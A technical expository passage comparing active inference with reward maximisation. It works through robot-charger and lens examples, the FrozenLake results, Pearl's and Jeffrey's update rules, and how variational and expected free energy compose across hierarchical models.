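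- **Lens:** whether the robot, with no idea which room it is in, wipes its dirty lens.

| Objective | Long shot | Mixture | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with no added terms | takes the long shot | certain outcome | indifferent |
| Cross-entropy planning | takes the certain 3 | certain outcome | indifferent |
| Risk-minimising planning | takes the certain 3 | gamble | indifferent |
| Planning with expected free energy | takes the certain 3 | gamble | wipes it |

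Plain inference chooses the long shot because it weights each result by exp(r). The long shot scores 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, and the alternative scores e³, or about 20, even though the long shot's expected reward is only 0.1. Plain inference overestimates the chance of a lucky result because it assumes success when inferring actions. Cross-entropy planning removes this optimism with a correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024), and so amounts to maximising expected reward. Risk-minimising planning also favours varied future states, which is why it prefers the gamble. As before, only expected free energy gives the robot a reason to wipe its lens.

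A reward maximiser and an active inference agent can therefore have the same preferences and act differently. Nuijten and colleagues add that the temperature of the preferences (1/β) is part of the model while the entropy terms are part of the objective, so a designer can change one without changing the other.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when an active inference agent would choose the same actions as a reward maximiser. They assume finitely many states, actions and steps, and known transition probabilities. They let β grow without limit, so C becomes uniform over the most rewarding states and zero everywhere else.

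Under these conditions, any action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes the one whose future states are most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as leaving options open. If the agent cannot observe states directly, the result still holds as long as its inference is exact, and the agent also favours informative observations when breaking ties.

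This covers sequences that the agent fixes in advance. A better plan may let later actions depend on what happens, and a plan of this kind that earns the most expected reward from every state and time is called Bellman optimal. Here the planning scheme matters:

| Scheme | How it scores an action | Bellman optimal as β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard active inference | adds up the weights of all the fixed sequences that begin with it | for a horizon of one step |
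| Sophisticated inference | assumes the agent will choose the best action at each later step | for any finite horizon |

A two-step example shows how the standard scheme can fail. Behind the first door, the agent lands in a left or right room with equal probability and can see which. It then receives a reward of 1 if it presses the button that matches the room. Behind the second door, it receives 0.6 whatever it does. Under the standard scheme, the agent compares fixed sequences of actions, which specify the button in advance, so it values the first door at 0.5 and chooses the second. Under sophisticated inference, the agent takes into account that it will see the room before pressing a button, so it values the first door at 1 and chooses it. This method works back from the last decision to the first, as backward induction does.

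A reward maximiser that compared only fixed sequences of actions would make the same mistake as the standard scheme, so the mistake doesn't come from using preference distributions. Da Costa and colleagues also note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference, so the reward it earns in practice depends on how good the approximation is.

The theorem shows that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference. It doesn't show that agents with soft preferences maximise reward, because in the limit the information gain only breaks ties. For a given finite problem, a large finite β is enough for reward maximisation.

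### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Adding information gain to the reward function cannot close the remaining gap if rewards attach only to states, actions and observations. Wiping the lens yields 0.368 nats of information when the robot has no idea which room it is in, 0.146 when it is 90% sure and nothing when it is certain. To match the case of certainty, the extra reward for wiping would have to be zero in both the charging room and the storeroom. Its expected value would then be zero for every belief, including the one where the information gain is 0.368 nats.

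A reward function that matches expected free energy has to depend on the agent's belief. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent does not see the state directly. Researchers often solve one by treating the agent's belief as the state, which turns the problem into a "belief MDP". Wei shows that minimising expected free energy takes this form, with expected log preference plus information gain as the reward for each belief and action.

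Rewards on beliefs are not unique to active inference either. Wei points to ρ-POMDPs, which Araya and colleagues introduced in 2010 for tasks such as exploring an area, where reducing uncertainty may be the whole aim. A typical ρ-POMDP reward is the negative of the uncertainty that the agent expects to have left after its next observation. This reward favors an agent that is already certain, whereas information gain favors one that still has something to learn. With a clean lens, a robot with no idea where it is gets an uncertainty reward of −0.325 and an information gain of 0.368, while a robot that is certain of its location gets 0 for both. An agent could therefore keep earning information gain by repeatedly losing track of where it is and finding out again. Wei warns more generally that the information term may distract an agent from its task.

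A reward maximiser also looks for information, but only when the information could improve a later choice. Suppose the robot must plug itself in, either in its current room or after crossing to the other, and earns a reward of 1 if it plugs in where the charging point is. It succeeds half the time with no idea where it is, and with probability 0.9 after a clean reading, so the reading is worth 0.4. If both rooms had a charging point, the reading would be worth nothing, but its information gain would still be 0.368 nats. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, also by Nuijten and colleagues, describes active inference as treating information gain as an objective in its own right.

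This makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether people are following active inference or maximising reward. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open, as active inference predicts. They acknowledge that exploration usually earns more reward in the long run, so this behaviour does not contradict reward maximisation. A cleaner test would be whether people seek information that cannot affect any later reward.

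Wei asks how well information gain stands in for the real value of information. He compares three planners, all of which update their beliefs as observations arrive:

- The Bayes-optimal planner takes future observations into account and maximises reward.
- The open-loop planner maximises reward but plans as if it would observe nothing more.
- The expected free energy planner is an open-loop planner with information gain added to its reward.

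He derives an upper limit on how much reward each open-loop planner loses relative to the Bayes-optimal one. The limit is lower for the planner with the information bonus, and he concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. On this account, the bonus compensates for planning open-loop.

The bonus improves the limit only modestly, because the part of the limit that depends on information grows with the square of the planning horizon, while the reduction grows in proportion to the horizon. If the largest reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, meaning each step's reward counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, the bonus removes about 11% of that part. With a discount factor of 0.99, it removes about 1%. Reducing the limit on the loss also doesn't guarantee that the loss itself will fall.

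The proof needs strong assumptions too. Wei assumes that the planner with the bonus is no worse than the planner without it on one measure of distance from the optimum. He also assumes that every action yields at least 2 nats of information, but the robot's two-valued sensor can yield at most 0.693 nats. He calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero, which leaves little difference between the planners.

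The justification does not apply to sophisticated inference. That scheme already takes future observations into account, so its expected reward includes their value for later choices. Adding information gain may make it explore too much. The scheme that does best in Da Costa and colleagues' theorem therefore has the least use for the information term when the goal is to maximise reward.

### A comparison on a frozen lake

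Sajid and colleagues compared the frameworks in a 3 × 3 version of FrozenLake. The agent starts in one corner and looks for a Frisbee. One of two tiles holds the Frisbee, and the other has a hole. An episode ends when the agent reaches either tile or after 15 steps, and finding the Frisbee scores 100. They gave the active inference agent log preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, so the Frisbee was e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the hole under C.

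Each agent completed 200 runs of 500 episodes. The Frisbee stayed in place in one version of the lake and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

| Agent | Frisbee stays | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
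| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each move by trial and error. The Bayesian agent keeps a distribution over possible models of the lake and plans using models sampled from it. The agent without preferences found the Frisbee half the time because it seeks only information, and falling into the hole reveals the Frisbee's position as well as reaching the Frisbee does.

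The large gap in the last column comes from the agents' models, not their goals. The active inference agent's model included a variable for which of the two tiles held the Frisbee, so after one failure it could infer that the Frisbee had moved to the other tile. Five failures in 500 episodes would give a score of 99.0, close to the 98.9 it achieved. The reinforcement learning agents had to unlearn what they had learned, and took about 40 episodes to recover the first time the Frisbee moved. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about the context might perform equally well.

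Sajid and colleagues' second test bears more directly on rewards and preferences. They converted several reward schemes into preferences. A reward of −100 became a log preference of −ln 5, so one nat corresponded to about 62 points of reward. Whenever the Frisbee carried a positive reward, the Bayesian and active inference agents both scored above 99 and within half a point of each other. With no rewards or preferences, they scored 40 and 44 respectively, while the Q-learner went round in circles and scored zero. Sajid and colleagues describe this as an implicit equivalence between Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning and active inference, but caution that results from one small environment are not conclusive.

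They also mention an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2018) in the video game *Doom* that isolates the information term better. Active inference agents did better than otherwise similar agents that lacked the term. For larger tasks, *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reviews work on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks and finds that active inference often performs about as well as classical algorithms. Comparable scores suggest that the method is workable, but they are weak evidence on whether preferences are better than rewards.

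### Whether preferences replace reward design

Since the mountain-car paper of 2009, Friston and his collaborators have presented active inference as a way to do without reward. Torresan and colleagues write that the framework "tries to dispense with the notion of reward". Sajid and colleagues give a practical reason to use it. They argue that reward functions are hard to write, that a badly written one can teach an agent the wrong behaviour, and that active inference avoids the problem by using prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) similarly claims that, in robotics, putting preferences inside the generative model "avoids a separate reward-design layer".

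*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences from rewards by where the goal is located. It argues that rewards in reinforcement learning belong to the environment, so each environment must supply its own signal, while an active inference agent has its own preferences and would pursue them anywhere. Researchers do usually build the two kinds of agent this way. But a designer can also give a reinforcement learning agent a reward that it computes from its own observations, and it would then pursue the same outcomes in any environment that produced them. Researchers can also do the reverse, by treating the environment's reward as one of an active inference agent's observations.

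The main reply is that choosing C is the same task as designing a reward. Shin and colleagues also take this view, and the exponential formula supports it. A designer who gives a high reward to the wrong outcome would make the same mistake by giving it a high preferred probability. In the FrozenLake study, the researchers chose the values of 4 and −4, just as they chose the rewards for the other agents.

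Sajid and colleagues' best answer is that an agent can learn its own preferences from what it encounters, as the Pepper agents did. On this lake, some agents kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer it, while others kept falling into the hole and came to prefer the hole. An agent that learned about the lake while learning its preferences explored at first, but after five episodes it was going straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count such an agent as successful because they judge agents by whether their behavior becomes consistent. Nobody had to design a reward, but someone who wanted an agent to seek the Frisbee would still have to choose that preference for it.

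In one respect, C is harder to specify than a reward function. Wei concludes that behaviour is Bayes-optimal only if the designer makes preferences strong enough for the total reward to outweigh the total information gain. The strength needed depends on how much there is to learn in the environment, which the designer may not know in advance.

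## Planning as conditioning on preferred outcomes

In perception, an agent infers which hidden state probably caused an observation. Tull and colleagues treat planning as the same kind of inference. The agent supposes that it will attain its preferred outcomes and infers which policy probably led to them.

Suppose the robot has a battery gauge that can read "full", "half" or "empty", and its preference distribution C assigns these readings probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. An old charger always leaves the battery half full. A new charger is equally likely to fill the battery or drain it. The robot has no habit that favours either charger.

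We can do this inference by simulating 2,000 futures, 1,000 with each charger, and keeping each future with a probability equal to the C of its reading. The old charger gives 1,000 "half" readings, and we keep about 250 of them. The new one gives 500 "full" readings, of which we keep 350, and 500 "empty" readings, of which we keep 25. The new charger accounts for 375 of the 625 futures we keep, so its probability in the robot's plan is 0.6.

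In the string diagram, the habit prior E is at the bottom, with the model's channel from policies to outcomes above it. The preferences C go on top, turned upside down to form an effect, while a copy of the policy wire stays open. The diagram then gives a weight for each policy, and dividing each weight by their sum gives the plan.

### Two rules for uncertain evidence

If the robot had a hard preference for "full", we would keep only the futures that end in "full". A soft preference is more like uncertain evidence, for which there are two established rules. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) uses a medical test to compare them. The disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive.

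Jeffrey's rule treats the 80% as the new probability of a positive result. It averages the probability of disease after a positive result (15.4%) and after a negative one (0.1%), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Pearl's rule treats 0.8 and 0.2 as the strength of the evidence for each result. It gives a sick person a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and a healthy person a weight of 0.23, multiplies these by the prior probabilities and normalises once at the end.

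Minimising variational free energy gives a third answer. When the observation is uncertain, it takes a weighted geometric average of the posteriors for each possible observation. Tull and colleagues point out that it reproduces Bayes' rule only when the observation is definite, though researchers often state the equivalence without this restriction.

| Confidence that the test was positive | Jeffrey | Pearl | Free energy |
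|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The 50% row shows why the rules differ. Under Pearl's rule, evidence that favours neither result changes nothing, so the probability of disease stays at 1%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the effect of the evidence depends on how far it differs from the forecast. Only 5.9% of tests were expected to be positive, so a 50% chance of a positive result is a large change. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement, and doesn't claim either is right in general.

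The choice of rule matters for planning because preferences are often soft, but it makes no difference to perception in most active inference models because their observations are definite. The simulation with the chargers followed Pearl's rule. Under Jeffrey's rule, the robot would consider each reading separately. Only the new charger could produce "full" or "empty", and only the old one could produce "half", so the plan would give the new charger a probability of 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75. In effect, Jeffrey's rule divides each entry of C by that reading's prior probability, averaged over the robot's policies.

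A follow-up paper, *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021), makes the contrast precise. Pearl's rule raises the expected value of the evidence, which in planning is the expected value of C. Jeffrey's rule lowers the divergence between the evidence and the prediction. Tull and colleagues overstate these results when they say that Pearl's rule maximises the expected value and Jeffrey's rule minimises the divergence. If the robot picked a charger at random, its expected C would be 0.3125. Sampling from Pearl's plan raises this to 0.325, which is still less than the 0.375 it would get by always using the new charger.

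The rules also differ when several pieces of evidence arrive in turn. Jacobs notes that Pearl updates give the same result in any order, while Jeffrey updates may not. An agent that conditions on two preferences by Pearl's rule therefore gets the same plan whichever it applies first.

### The exact plan

Tull and colleagues develop the version that uses Pearl's rule and leave Jeffrey's for future work. Suppose the agent has made a definite observation o and has a preference distribution C over a future observation o′. Its exact plan is

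plan(π) ∝ E(π) × P(o|π) × Σ C(o′) P(o′|π, o).

The first factor is the habit prior. The second is the probability of the agent's observations so far, assuming it is following π. The third is the expected value of C under the agent's forecast.

For the robot that has just read "dark" and prefers "light" with probability 0.9, staying has an expected C of 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.244, and crossing has 0.756. Without habits, the robot crosses with probability 0.76 under the exact plan and 0.80 under the standard softmax rule. With its three-to-one habit of staying, these probabilities fall to 0.51 and 0.58. Both methods make crossing more likely than staying here, but the exact plan does so by a slightly smaller margin.

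Computing the exact plan requires summing over every present state and every possible future, which is impractical in large models. The standard rule replaces the second factor, P(o|π), with e^(−F) and the third, expected C, with e^(−G). The first replacement changes nothing when the observation is definite and inference is exact, because e^(−F) then equals P(o|π). The second replacement changes more.

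### Expected C and expected log C

The exact plan is based on the average of C, while expected free energy averages the logarithm of C, adds the information gain and reverses the sign. The logarithm gives low values of C much more weight, and the information gain makes the source of the uncertainty matter.

A third option shows both effects. The robot can use the old charger, which leaves the battery half full, and then read a faulty gauge that shows "full" or "empty" at random. The readings are as unpredictable as those after the new charger, but they carry no information about the battery.

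| Policy | Expected C | Average surprise under C | Information gain | G | e^(−G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old charger, good gauge | 0.250 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.250 |
| New charger, good gauge | 0.375 | 1.676 | 0.693 | 0.983 | 0.374 |
| Old charger, faulty gauge | 0.375 | 1.676 | 0 | 1.676 | 0.187 |

Exact conditioning ranks both gambles above the certain "half". Under expected free energy, the robot ranks the new charger first, because it will learn from the good gauge whether the battery filled. It ranks the faulty gauge last, because that randomness comes from the observation channel and the robot learns nothing from it. The exact planner cannot make this distinction. It sums over the hidden states before it applies C, so it always gives the same weight to two policies with the same forecast of readings.

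The exact planner's seemingly mistaken preference for the faulty gauge is partly the fault of the designer, who defined the preferences over readings. If C applied to the battery's true charge, both policies with the old charger would score 0.25. The preference for the new charger would remain, because it comes from averaging C.

Apart from the effects of habits and past observations, exact conditioning ranks policies by expected reward, where C(o) is the reward for outcome o. The ranking therefore satisfies the independence axiom, which expected free energy can violate. It also gives no weight to information for its own sake.

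Under the exponential translation between rewards and preferences, the designer's reward is proportional to ln C. An agent that averages C therefore averages an exponential of the reward, which favours long shots. Nuijten and colleagues describe an agent that used this plain inference, took the long shot and was indifferent to wiping the lens.

Sharper preferences make the difference larger. Tripling the sharpness parameter β cubes every entry of C and renormalises. Exact conditioning then favours the new charger over the old one by about 11 to 1, up from 1.5 to 1. Minimising expected free energy favours the old charger once β exceeds about 2.4, because the difference in expected log preference then outweighs the 0.693 nats of information. A designer who sharpens C to make an agent more careful would succeed if the agent minimises expected free energy, but would make an exact planner take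 more risks. Exact conditioning favours the old charger only when β is below about 0.34. As β approaches zero, C becomes nearly flat, and the exact planner's ranking approaches the ranking by expected log C.

### From the exact plan to expected free energy

Tull and colleagues present their derivation of the rule softmax(ln E − F − G) as the most transparent so far. They object that earlier justifications usually treated the expected free energy, G, as a kind of prior over policies. An agent has to infer its present state before it can calculate G, so G is hardly something it believes beforehand. Their derivation instead starts from the exact plan and approximates its factors.

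This explains the shape of the rule well. The plan multiplies habits, evidence about the present and a score for the future, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The remaining step is to show that e^(−G) approximates expected C. The paper calls expected C an upper bound on e^(−G) as well as an approximation to it, and the argument has two parts:

- Information gain is never negative, so G is at most the average surprise under C. It follows that e^(−G) is at least e^(−average surprise).
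- The exponential of an average logarithm is never more than the ordinary average, a case of Jensen's inequality. It follows that e^(−average surprise) is at most expected C.

Both e^(−G) and expected C are therefore at least as large as e^(−average surprise), but either could be the larger of the two. The claimed bound fails when an agent prefers two outcomes equally, expects each with probability 0.5 and will observe without error which one occurs. Risk and ambiguity are then both zero, so G = 0 and e^(−G) = 1, while expected C is only 0.5. With the faulty gauge, expected C is larger, at 0.375 compared with 0.187 for e^(−G). The step is therefore an approximation and not a bound in either direction.

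The error can change the plan. If the agent with two equally good outcomes also has a second policy that always produces the first outcome, exact conditioning assigns each policy a probability of 0.5. Under expected free energy, the random policy gets a probability of 2/3, because its outcome carries information. With n equally good outcomes, e^(−G) for the fully random policy is n times too large.

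For the new charger, e^(−G) is 0.374 and expected C is 0.375. They nearly match by coincidence, because taking the logarithm before averaging lowers the score by about as much as the information gain raises it. The approximation is reliable when each policy has one nearly certain outcome, since there is then little to average or learn. In the grid that Torresan and colleagues used, every move has a fixed effect, so an agent that has learned the grid would get the same policy weights from both methods.

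Tull and colleagues acknowledge that more work could be done on how well the approximations hold. The problem does not affect their theorems about joining models, which concern variational free energy. The University of Bamberg's repository still listed the paper as a preprint in December 2025.

An agent that aims to approximate expected C could use e^(−average surprise), which is a true lower bound and needs only the second part of the argument. Information gain enters in the first part, where the argument replaces average surprise with G. Conditioning on preferred outcomes therefore gives no reason to seek information, which limits how much the derivation explains. Millidge and colleagues objected to the usual derivation of G on similar grounds.

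### A distribution or an effect

Tull and colleagues describe a disagreement between active inference and reinforcement learning in terms of the difference between a distribution and an effect. Active inference represents preferences as a distribution over future observations. Preferences could instead be an effect, whose values need not sum to one. Tull and colleagues suggest that Pearl's rule may be the most natural way to plan with an effect, while Jeffrey's rule may suit perception, where an uncertain observation is naturally a distribution.

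In the exact plan, the agent already uses C as an effect. Replacing 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 with 14, 5 and 1 would not change the robot's plan, because the final normalisation cancels the factor of 20. The values also don't need a finite sum. The delivery robot with no limit on parcels had no preference distribution when its reward was 1 per parcel, but it could still plan with the corresponding effect, as long as each policy had a finite expected value.

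Jeffrey's rule needs C to be a distribution, since it uses the entries of C as the weights of an average. Expected free energy can rank policies even if C isn't normalized. If we multiply C by 20, every policy's G falls by ln 20 and the plan doesn't change. However, the first term of G would no longer be a divergence, and a value of zero for that term would no longer mean a perfect match.

How an agent uses a set of positive numbers affects its choices more than whether the numbers sum to one. A reward maximiser that treated 14, 5 and 1 as rewards would choose the new charger, with an expected reward of 7.5 against 5. If it treated their logarithms as rewards, it would choose the old one. An agent that minimises risk would instead try to bring about the outcomes in those proportions.

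An effect is also not quite a reward function. Unlike rewards, effects cannot be negative, so a designer must shift or exponentiate rewards before using them as effects. Adding 10 to each of the values 14, 5 and 1 lowers the plan's probability for the new charger from 0.60 to 0.54, but it would not change a reward maximiser's choice.

### The link to evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the one that would do most to bring about a good outcome. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) expresses the evidential theory in string diagrams. These diagrams can include processes that fail, so a diagram can impose a constraint by discarding every run that violates it. The extended version, *Partial Markov Categories* (2025), describes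 the construction as a blend of existing diagram languages for random processes and for partial functions.

To evaluate an action, Di Lavore and Román constrain the model so that the agent takes it, normalise what remains and average the utility. The exact planner works in the other direction, fixing the outcome and inferring the policy. Bayes' rule connects the two. If C(o) is the probability that outcome o counts as a success, then

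P(π | success) ∝ E(π) × P(success | π).

If utility equals C, and habit and past evidence support every policy equally, the most probable policy is the one that evidential decision theory recommends. But the planner gives a distribution over policies instead of a single recommendation, and a strong habit can outweigh a better chance of success.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains 1 unit of money. An accurate predictor has put 1,000 units in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box receive 990 on average and agents who take both receive 11. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory recommends taking both because the prediction is already made and the second box always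 adds 1. An exact planner that used the payoffs as an effect and had no habits would take one box with probability 0.99.

Conditioning looks worse in the smoking-lesion problem. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −1,000. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the gene, and everyone with the gene gets cancer, the expected utility is −799 conditional on smoking and −200 conditional on not smoking. An evidential reasoner therefore chooses not to smoke, although this does nothing to prevent cancer. Di Lavore and Román say that such cases need careful modelling, and mention the view that causal interventions handle them better. They leave a comparison of the theories for later work.

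One repair is to let the agent observe its own desire to smoke. If the gene affects smoking only through this desire, an agent that knows its desire gets no further evidence about the gene from smoking, so its choice depends only on the value of smoking itself.

The usual active inference models avoid the problem in another way, because nothing in them causes the policy. Conditioning on the policy then gives the same forecast as intervening to set it, so the evidential and causal theories agree, provided the model has the causes right.

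The problem returns if a hidden state influences both the policy and the outcome. Suppose half of all robots have a fault, and the room here has no effect on the sensor reading. A faulty robot stays where it is with probability 0.9, and its sensor reads "light" 20% of the time. A sound robot crosses with probability 0.9, and its sensor reads "light" 80% of the time. A robot that doesn't know whether it is faulty would give "light" a probability of 0.74 if it crosses and 0.26 if it stays. It would count crossing as a way to get the reading it prefers, although crossing cannot repair the sensor. A hierarchical model can have the same structure if an upper-level state sets both the lower level's habits and its initial hidden state.

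## Which free energies compose, and which do not

A hierarchical model consists of open models joined together, and each can have its own free energy. If these add up to the free energy of the whole, an agent can do much of its work one part at a time. Tull and colleagues prove that variational free energy, which an agent minimises in perception, adds up in this way. Preferences enter through expected free energy, which generally does not add up.

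### Variational free energy adds up

Tull and colleagues first extend variational free energy to an open model with input i, hidden state s and observation o:

F(q) = Σ q(i, s) [ln q(i, s) − ln P(s, o | i)].

The belief q now covers the input as well as the hidden state. The formula has no prior for the input, because another model supplies it. If the observation is uncertain, F is an average over its possible values.

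Suppose an upper model sends a signal z to a lower model, which produces the observation o. Let q₁ be the belief about everything hidden in the upper model, and q₂ the belief about z and everything hidden in the lower one. The first theorem is

F(whole; q₁ × q₂, o) = F(upper; q₁, q₂(z)) + F(lower; q₂, o).

q₂(z) is the lower model's belief about its own input, and it serves as the upper model's observation. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a complete history is the product of the two models' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The entropy of two independent beliefs is also the sum of their entropies.

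The second theorem covers two models side by side, with separate inputs and observations:

F(whole; q₁ × q₂, o₁ × o₂) = F(first; q₁, o₁) + F(second; q₂, o₂).

Tull and colleagues conclude from these results that an agent can minimise its total free energy by minimising it locally in each part. This needs qualifying, because models in sequence share the belief about z. Suppose the robot's upper model gives the charging room a probability of 0.2, and its lower model is the usual sensor, which is right 90% of the time. The robot reads "light".

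| Belief that it is in the charging room | F, upper model | F, lower model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | 2.303 | 2.526 |
| 0.69 | 1.183 | 0.164 | 1.347 |
| 0.9 | 1.471 | 0 | 1.471 |

The two terms add up to the total in every row, but they have different minima. The upper term is lowest if the robot is certain it is in the storeroom, and the lower term is lowest at 0.9, the belief the reading alone would support. The correct posterior, 0.69, minimises the total but neither term on its own. The lower model needs both the upper model's prediction and the reading to find it.

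Smithe and Perin (2025) state this condition in *AutoBayes*: optimising the parts is enough if priors and posteriors pass between them correctly. They also note that the slopes of the local free energies, which a learning algorithm follows, do not simply combine into the slope of the total. Adjusting the upper model changes the prior that reaches the lower one, and adjusting the lower model's inference changes the belief passed back up.

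The sequential theorem also requires the beliefs q₁ and q₂ to be independent. Suppose the robot is on a recharge or a delivery shift with equal probability, and the shift completely determines the room. After reading "light", the robot should assign probability 0.9 to "recharge shift, charging room" and 0.1 to "delivery shift, storeroom". No pair of independent beliefs can express this, because any uncertainty about either the shift or the room would give some probability to impossible combinations, which makes F infinite. The best independent beliefs assign probability 1 to the recharge shift and the charging room, with F = 0.799, while the correct posterior has F = 0.693.

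Smithe and Perin have a chain rule without this restriction. They let the belief about the upper model's hidden states depend on z:

F(whole) = average of F(upper, given z) + F(lower),

where the average is over the lower model's belief about z. In the example, the upper model contributes 0.693 for either room and the lower model contributes 0, so the total is correct.

The lower model's free energy is the open kind, with no prior for z. If both terms included that prior, the sum would count the surprise of the signal twice and come to 1.386. Smithe and Perin trace this difficulty to Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022). The divergence from the exact posterior obeys a simple chain rule, but variational free energy, which adds the surprise of the observation to that divergence, does not.

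A similar problem affects models placed side by side if their inputs are correlated. Suppose one switch controls the lamps in two rooms, so both are on or both are off with equal probability, and the robot sees without error that both are on. If each part uses its own prior of 0.5, each observation has a surprise of 0.693 nats. These add up to 1.386 nats, but the surprise of the pair is only 0.693. Smithe and Perin show that mutual information measures the loss when each part has only its own marginal of a joint prior. Making the switch a third part corrects the total, because the switch then has a free energy of 0.693 nats and each sensor has 0.

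### Putting preferences where the observation goes

The theorems, which do not include C, are about how an agent explains an observation it already has, whereas expected free energy scores observations the agent predicts.

One way to bring the preference distribution C under the theorems is to use it as the observation, which they allow to be any distribution. The agent would then infer its policy as if its future readings had already come from C. The resulting score adds up across levels. For the robot that has just read "dark", it also ranks the options sensibly, with 1.69 for staying and 0.41 for crossing, close to the G values of 1.76 and 0.36.

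This score composes, but it does not reward information, and it favors the wrong choice about the dirty lens. If the robot has no idea which room it is in, the score is 0.693 for leaving the lens dirty and 0.859 for wiping it, so the robot would leave it dirty. With a dirty lens, either room can explain a mixture of "light" and "dark" readings equally well, whereas with a clean lens some of those readings are improbable whichever room the robot is in.

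### Expected free energy for models side by side

Expected free energy needs its own calculation, which Tull and colleagues do not give but which follows from the definitions. Consider two models side by side under a fixed policy. Each observation depends only on its own model's hidden state, and the joint preference distribution is a product:

C(o₁, o₂) = C₁(o₁) × C₂(o₂).

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the average surprise under C is exactly the sum of the parts' averages. This is true however closely the two outcomes are related. The parts' ambiguities also sum, because each observation's noise depends only on its own hidden state.

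Risk does not add. It contains the logarithm of the predicted joint distribution Q(o₁, o₂), which is a product only if the outcomes are independent. Separating the independent part leaves

Risk(whole) = Risk₁ + Risk₂ + Σ Q(o₁, o₂) ln [Q(o₁, o₂) / (Q(o₁) Q(o₂))].

The last term is the mutual information of the two outcomes, I(o₁; o₂). Adding the ambiguities gives

G(whole) = G₁ + G₂ + I(o₁; o₂).

If the outcomes are independent under the policy, the extra term is zero and expected free energy adds up just as variational free energy does. It does not add up when the models share a cause, such as a common signal from an upper level.

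Suppose the charging room is warm as well as lit, and the robot has a thermometer as accurate as its light sensor. It prefers "light" and "warm" with probability 0.9 each and has no idea which room it is in. G is 0.836 for each sensor, which sums to 1.672. But the two readings agree 82% of the time, so they share 0.222 nats of mutual information, which raises G for the two sensors together to 1.894.

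The extra 0.222 corrects for double counting. Each reading alone yields 0.368 nats about the room, but the second repeats some of what the first reveals, so together they yield 0.514 instead of 0.736. Suppose the robot could replace the thermometer with an equally accurate sensor for whether a parcel has arrived, which is as likely as not and unrelated to the room. If the robot prefers "parcel" with probability 0.9, the parts still score 0.836 each, but the whole now scores 1.672. Without habits, the robot would choose the parcel sensor with probability 0.56, while an agent that only added local scores would be indifferent.

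*Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) derives G for an agent with two kinds of measurement, and the result has the same structure. Treating the measurements as independent splits the log preference into two terms, but the information term still involves both measurements together.

The formula also implies that, under expected free energy, a product of preferences is itself a preference for unrelated outcomes, even if the designer used one only to avoid stating how the outcomes should be related. Suppose two devices each show red or green, and the robot has no preference between the colours on either one, so every entry in C₁ and C₂ is 0.5. Under one policy a single fair coin sets both devices, and under another each device has its own fair coin. Scored separately, each device gets 0 under both policies. Scored together, they get 0.693 with the shared coin and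 0 with separate coins, so without habits the robot chooses separate coins with probability 2/3.

This also affects planning over time, where G is usually added up across future steps. Tull and colleagues treat all future observations as one combined outcome when they define the plan. Even if C is a product over time steps, the two methods differ when the observations are correlated, because the sum counts information from later observations that earlier ones may already have provided. If the robot has no idea where it is and stays put for two readings with a clean lens, the step-by-step total is 1.672 and the joint score is 1.894, exactly as with the light sensor and thermometer.

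### Expected free energy for models in sequence

Suppose the upper model sends a signal z to the lower model and C applies only to the final outcome o. For each value of z, the lower model has an expected free energy G(z). It seems natural for the upper model to average G(z) over its predicted distribution of signals.

The average surprise under C survives this averaging unchanged. The information gain does not, because in the whole model the signal is itself hidden, so the outcome can also be informative about z. The chain rule for mutual information is

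I(z, s; o) = I(z; o) + I(s; o | z),

where s is the lower model's hidden state. The lower model's own scores include only the second term, so

G(whole) = average of G(z) − I(z; o).

The correction now has the opposite sign. For models side by side, adding the scores counts some information twice, whereas averaging over the signals leaves some out.

The simplest case has two equally likely signals, each of which leads with certainty to a different outcome, and C gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. Given either signal, the lower model predicts one outcome with certainty, which diverges from the even preference by 0.693 nats, so the average over the two signals is also 0.693. The whole model predicts an even split, which matches C, so its G is 0.

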